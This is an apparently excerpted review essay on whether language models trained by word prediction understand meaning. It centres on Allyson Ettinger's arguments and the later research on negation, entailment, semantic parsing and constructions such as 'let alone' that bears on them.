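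The next year Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, and called it a stochastic parrot. Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, explains that the earlier paper was about the harms of building ever larger models, and that the phrase was one attempt to describe vividly how they generate text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that this text has no meaning because neither the training data nor the machine involves sharing thoughts with a listener. Their argument is about how the systems work and does not depend on test scores.

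Ettinger does not use the phrase in her 2022 slides, in *Sorting through the noise*, or in *COMPS*, and neither paper cites Bender, so she should not be counted for or against it. Her remark about children judging what is true of the world is close to Bender and Koller's point that children learn words by attending to things together with other people. But she is worried about the goal of training, while Bender and Koller are worried about the data. They allow that a model trained to predict words from text accompanied by photographs could learn some meaning from that data. Ettinger's worry would remain, because the model would still be learning to predict words.

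In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott distinguishes people who rule out understanding in advance, because they think models lack some necessary condition, from people who think the question is mainly about behaviour. Bender and Koller argue that models lack such a condition. Ettinger runs tests, which would be pointless if the answer were already settled.

Arguing from principle about what language models can't do is risky. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Language models now do this easily, although most have had training besides prediction.

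Tal Linzen questions the assumption about reference in a talk at Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities. He considers a student who has never met Peano and wrongly believes that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem. The student still refers to Peano, because the name was passed down through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him. Linzen argues that the words in a model's output refer for the same reason. It is harder to say whether the model itself refers, because that may require an intention. None of this affects Ettinger's argument, since a model could keep track of Sebastian's country perfectly without any contact with France.

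### How much meaning text can teach

The best case against Bender and Koller also bears on Ettinger's step 2. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Something is a postage stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery, and it could be made of glass or be too small to see. People also understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. On this view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role.

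If that is right, a model may be able to infer people's concepts from what they wrote, because those concepts shaped the writing, much as astronomers can infer gravity from the moon's movements. Meaning would then be one of the cues that help with prediction, and by step 1, training would favour learning it. Step 2 could still be true, because association might be enough to predict most text while the model learned something better than association from the rest.

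Piantadosi and Hill also argue that nobody can tell what a model means from its training objective, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. On this view, being trained to predict words does not by itself show that a model lacks understanding. Ettinger's conclusion is weaker than the claim that models do not understand, and she too looks for evidence in the models. Piantadosi and Hill's theory makes her tests more relevant. If knowing what "robin" means is a matter of drawing the right connections, then attributing a robin's properties to a wug is part of knowing it, and *COMPS* found that one irrelevant sentence could make models fail to do this. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that the models fully have human concepts, and they list more robust composition as one of the things the models still lack.

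Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, offer a more precise account of how text could reveal meaning. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. Their starting point is that speakers try to be informative. After "I have two cats", someone might add that one of them is orange, but would hardly add "I have at least one cat", which the listener already knows. Under idealised assumptions, sentence x entails sentence y when

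p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

The left side compares how often people follow x with y to how often they stop after x. The right side compares how often people repeat y to how often they stop after saying it once. If x entails y, then adding y to x is as uninformative as repeating y, so the two ratios match. A model with perfect estimates of these probabilities would therefore contain information about entailment, even though it had learned from text alone.

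But real writers do repeat themselves. Linzen's extreme example is a mathematical proof, whose author writes down every line even though each follows from the premises. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on language models and found that it detected entailment well above chance across many datasets, though in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. They attribute the error to the theory's assumption that people avoid redundancy. The theory needs revising, but the result still counts against any claim that word prediction teaches a model nothing about meaning.

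Merrill and colleagues' result counts less against Ettinger, whose definition of understanding requires a model to use the information it has. They recovered entailment by comparing the probabilities of sentences, but this does not show that the models would use it to answer a question. Linzen says in his talk that researchers often find a representation inside a model that distinguishes two meanings, such as who saw whom, even though the model does not use it when answering, and he would not call that understanding.

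## Larger models, and what is known of any change in her view

In November 2022, Ettinger told a seminar that basic aspects of meaning beyond the single word remained unsolved. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and by the following spring chatbots were getting some of her test items right.

### What she said as models grew

One of these items described a snowy drive and asked for a prediction of what Albert's father handed him. BERT predicted a note or a gun, but by May 2023, as Quanta Magazine reported, ChatGPT and Google's Bard predicted a shovel. A single item is weak evidence, especially one that had been public for four years.

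Negation had improved less. Ettinger told the magazine that negation failures "tended to be fairly consistent as models got larger", and that general world knowledge doesn't help. Asked which animals have wings but don't have paws or lay eggs, Bard answered that there were none. ChatGPT named bats, but added flying squirrels and flying lemurs, which have no wings. Ettinger left open whether larger models would master negation, saying "We can't actually guarantee that that will happen", and suspected that it would take a move away from word prediction.

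Other research from 2023 mostly supports her remark about size. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a study in which Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models on six negation benchmarks. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, or were even less sensitive to negation. Only instruction tuning, further training on following requests, eased the problem. Quanta also cites Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz, who found ChatGPT better at negation than earlier models. Jang credits the human feedback in its training.

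Reruns of Ettinger's tests gave mixed results. When Shivagunde and colleagues tested GPT-3 on her negation sentences and on their own larger sets, adding "not" changed the model's top word every time. For the larger version of BERT, this happened in only a third of Ettinger's original pairs. A changed word can still be wrong, but "not" clearly affected GPT-3's predictions.

On the enlarged role-reversal set, model size made little difference. GPT-3 ranked the target verb among its top five words for 24.6% of sentences, compared with 21.5% for the larger BERT and 29.0% for the best version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT far smaller than GPT-3. GPT-3 had written these sentences, so Shivagunde and colleagues suggest that it could produce such examples without being able to solve them. But the researchers had discarded about two thirds of what GPT-3 wrote, and people seldom agreed on the verbs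 either.

### Her joint papers on newer models

Linguists use Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, to write down who did what to whom as a graph that leaves out the sentence's wording. In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (2023), Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to produce these graphs for 30 sentences. They took ten of the sentences from websites published that year and annotated these themselves, in case the models had memorised published graphs. They judged the results by hand and accepted any reasonable analysis, even if it differed from the official one.

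Without examples, the models identified the main event in about 40% of sentences and produced no acceptable graphs. With five worked examples, they identified the main event in 70% to 80% of sentences, but the share of acceptable graphs rose only for GPT-4, to about 10%. The team then asked for the same information in plain English and got similar errors. Given "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows", GPT-4 wrongly found two separate events in both its graph and its English answer. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the models may have difficulty analysing meaning, not just writing graphs.

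However, people can understand a sentence without being able to analyse it. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) makes this point against critics who ask models to draw syntax trees, noting that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't draw one. Ettinger and colleagues say they are testing what models know about language, not how well they use it. The plain-English questions make their study harder to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence about understanding in Ettinger's sense than a test in which the model has to act on the information in a sentence.

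*Scoring Both Directions* (Dan, 2026), a similar study of newer models, shows how far the two abilities can diverge. It used a different notation, for which a hand-written grammar can translate English sentences into graphs and back. Given a graph and three examples, Claude Opus 5 wrote sentences that closely matched the originals and kept the meaning. When the grammar turned these sentences back into graphs, the graphs matched the input almost as well as those made from the original sentences did (89.8 against 91.0 out of 100).

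In the other direction, from sentence to graph, Opus 5 was exactly right for 1.4% of sentences, compared with 50.5% for the grammar's own parser. Many of its errors concerned the grammar's own conventions, such as which of two labels to use for "find". Others were more serious, since even between words it had labelled correctly, it recovered only 84% of the links, compared with 95% for the parser. The result supports the 2023 warning against using a prompted model as an expert annotator. But a model that can turn a graph into a faithful sentence is using the information in the graph, so its failure to write the graph doesn't show a general failure to handle meaning.

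In the earlier tests with the wug and the dax, models had often given a property to whichever creature came last. In Ettinger's other main paper from this period, *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024), Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald tested whether instructions and worked examples would fix this. They gave up to six examples to each of 12 models, which had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters.

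If the first creature has the property in all six examples, a model can learn to pick the first creature instead of making the inference. Misra and colleagues therefore tested each model both on items where the position rule gave the right answer and on items where it gave the wrong one. A model that makes the inference should do well on both.

With the original wording, most models improved from chance to about the level of their knowledge of the real animals. This contradicts the strongest reading of the earlier result, that such models can't make the inference at all. But after a small change, in which the passage ended with "Which one of them has a flat tail?" and the model had to name the creature, many models again followed the position rule, and some fell below chance when that rule gave the wrong answer. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B stayed above chance throughout.

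The four instruction-tuned models were also above chance on both versions. One of them, a version of OLMo, still favoured the creature mentioned first, even after examples in which the correct answer was always the one mentioned last. The paper concludes that models have not yet mastered the inference robustly. This is close to what Ettinger had said before ChatGPT, though the paper acknowledges much more success.

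She also co-authored *Faith and Fate* (2023), which tests models on multi-step problems such as long multiplication, and *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), which is about models producing things they may not understand. Both papers have many authors, so they are not statements of her view alone.

### "Not" in the models of 2025 and 2026

Some newer models handle negation well in formal reasoning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Models that scored above 90% overall generally handled negation well too. GPT-4o was an exception. When given no examples, it scored at chance or below on three of the seven patterns that involve negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that accuracy can also differ greatly depending on whether the same negation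 is written as a prefix or as the word "not".

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked inside six open-weight models. They used pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a ___" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", and compared the probabilities the models gave to two answers, one correct for each prompt. The models favored the correct answer on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones.

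But "not" shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction at least 95% of the time. BERT's 0% score on the robin sentences could not show such a shift.

Zhou and colleagues traced how two of the models process negation. Early layers carry information about "not" to the word it negates. Middle layers then pass on a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" makes "solid" more probable. Later layers work against this by promoting words associated with "gas". When the researchers stopped these later layers from using the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negative prompts rose to between 64% and 69% across the six models.

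Zhou and colleagues' result counts strongly against Ettinger's early suggestion that models may not be able to learn what "not" implies from word prediction, since the models built a representation of "not gas", which is an example of composition. The result also supports her other claim, that association can override meaning. Understanding in her sense requires models to use the information they represent, and these models often failed to do so.

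Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested more recent models on questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city other than Madrid is a correct answer. They counted how often a model that correctly answered the ordinary question gave the same answer to the negative one.

| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71.1% |
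| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |

The last two models are not their makers' strongest, but both are far more capable than anything Ettinger tested in 2019. Her remark that models still struggled with negation therefore holds for some recent commercial models. The Gemma results are evidence against her remark about scale, since the largest of the three models repeated itself much less often than the smallest.

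People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and someone who heard the question might take it for a mistake and answer "Madrid". Models may do the same, which would also explain why they repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. The benchmark also includes unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___", which have the same weakness as "A robin is not a ___". These tests are better evidence that models handle unusual negatives unreliably than that they would misread an ordinary "not" in conversation.

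Yoon and colleagues also found that each model tended to have a default substitute, such as "Paris" for a capital, and was more likely to fail when that default was the answer it had to avoid. Oddness alone doesn't explain this bias so easily. In Gemma, "not" weakens retrieval of the original answer and strengthens the default. The model does not reliably identify the answer to exclude and then choose another.

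### "Let alone" and invented languages

From "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a reader can infer that the tiny rock is easier to lift. But a model might predict this just from knowing about rocks. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, removed that advantage by comparing the sentence with one that has "or" in place of "let alone". If E is the follow-up that says lifting the tiny rock is easier and H is the one that says it is harder, a model passes when

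log p(E | let alone) − log p(H | let alone) > log p(E | or) − log p(H | or)

Knowledge about rocks affects both sides, so a model can't pass on that knowledge alone. The researchers tested 36 models on this phrase and three like it, such as "much less". Most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters, a range that includes both sizes of BERT in Ettinger's study, did no better than chance. A few models of around 400 million parameters were right more than 90% of the time, and most larger ones did better than chance.

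Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to predict words, also handled "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". Here "let alone" falsely implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift than huge ones, but it still made a follow-up matching that implication more probable. Pythia learned where "let alone" can appear in a sentence long before it learned what the phrase implies.

This is some of the best evidence against a general reading of Ettinger's argument from prediction. A model can learn a rare phrase's effect on meaning from text alone, and its size affects whether it does. The test is lenient because, like the sensitivity measure for "not", it requires only a shift in the right direction. Scivetti and colleagues also found that every model trained on about as much text as a person encounters failed the tests of meaning. That fits Ettinger's view that children learn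 language differently, although the study could not clearly separate the effects of text quantity and model size.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, asked models to write in invented languages from written descriptions, without examples. The rules made correct answers look unlike ordinary text. In one control, which resembles Ettinger's tests with irrelevant words, the prompt listed rare pairs of letters but asked for an ordinary English story. Those pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs GPT-4o wrote. When the prompt presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the figure was 57%. The letters were in both prompts, so their presence alone can't explain the difference.

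In a harder task, the models had to translate into a code of digits and punctuation under about 17 rules. Only Qwen, which was allowed to reason before answering, came close, with a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and Llama and OLMo scored 0. Zimmerman and colleagues say the study disproves a strong version of the parrot claim, which holds that models use only superficial patterns, but they do not claim that models have human-like understanding. The study doesn't refute the original argument by Bender and colleagues, which is not about performance. Nor does it refute Ettinger, who had not said that models rely only on such patterns.

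Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, offer a simpler example. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12 because it has picked up that each given answer is one too high. They take this to show that models do more than give the most likely next word. But 12 is the most likely continuation of the whole prompt, so the example instead shows that predicting a word well can require working out a rule.

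### Whether feedback is the shift she called for

Developers have added other training goals to word prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes whole answers, and training makes the kinds that people prefer more probable. Other reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program has checked and found correct, such as the result of a calculation. This is closer to what Ettinger said children do when they judge whether something is true. But developers apply these methods to models that have already learned to predict words. It is unclear from her short remark in Quanta whether she would count these additions as the shift she had in mind.

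Improvements from instruction tuning don't settle the question either. In its simplest form, this tuning still trains the model to predict words, but on text that shows good answers to requests. Lupyan reports preliminary tests suggesting that even a little tuning can bring out an ability that was hard to see. Before tuning, the models struggled to write grammatical but meaningless sentences. They could do it after tuning on a small set of instructions that contained no examples of this task.

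Yoon and colleagues' attempt to repair negation points the same way. They took the scores from which a model computes its probabilities and exaggerated the change that "not" already made to them:

new scores = original scores + β × (scores with "not" − original scores), with β at least 1

They chose β so that another answer would score higher than the original, by a wider margin when the model had been more confident. Training Gemma towards these scores raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on other kinds. Its general abilities hardly changed. The model had already learned to respond to "not", but it needed to respond more strongly.

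Ordinary training on correct answers did equally well by that measure, but it taught the model a shortcut. On the kind of question used in training, the model began repeating the same few answers. It failed more often than before when the answer to avoid was its usual substitute. Ettinger and Yu had run into the same problem when they tried to teach composition with scrambled sentences.

The evidence so far doesn't show that developers need to abandon word prediction, since Pythia learned "let alone" from word prediction alone. Adding feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will handle "not" correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are commercial assistants, which developers routinely train with feedback, and they still repeated many of the answers they should have excluded.

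### Her work since 2023

Ettinger has been at the Allen Institute for AI since 2023. On her page, she describes herself as a senior research scientist working with the team that pre-trains OLMo, the institute's family of open language models. She specialises in choosing training data and testing what different data contribute, and has recently focused on midtraining, a later stage of pre-training that usually uses more carefully selected text. The latest news on the page, from November 2025, is the release of Olmo 3, which includes a model that reasons at length before answering. She lists her research on analysing and evaluating models as prior work.

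The page lists no talk, interview or paper since 2023 in which she revises her view of understanding. The 2024 paper with Misra and Mahowald gives more reason for optimism than the earlier tests about what models can do with examples and instructions, but it still finds that many models fall back on shallow patterns. Her change of job does not show that her view has changed. Someone could work on training data because they think prediction is enough for understanding, or because they think it isn't and want to find out what better data can do.
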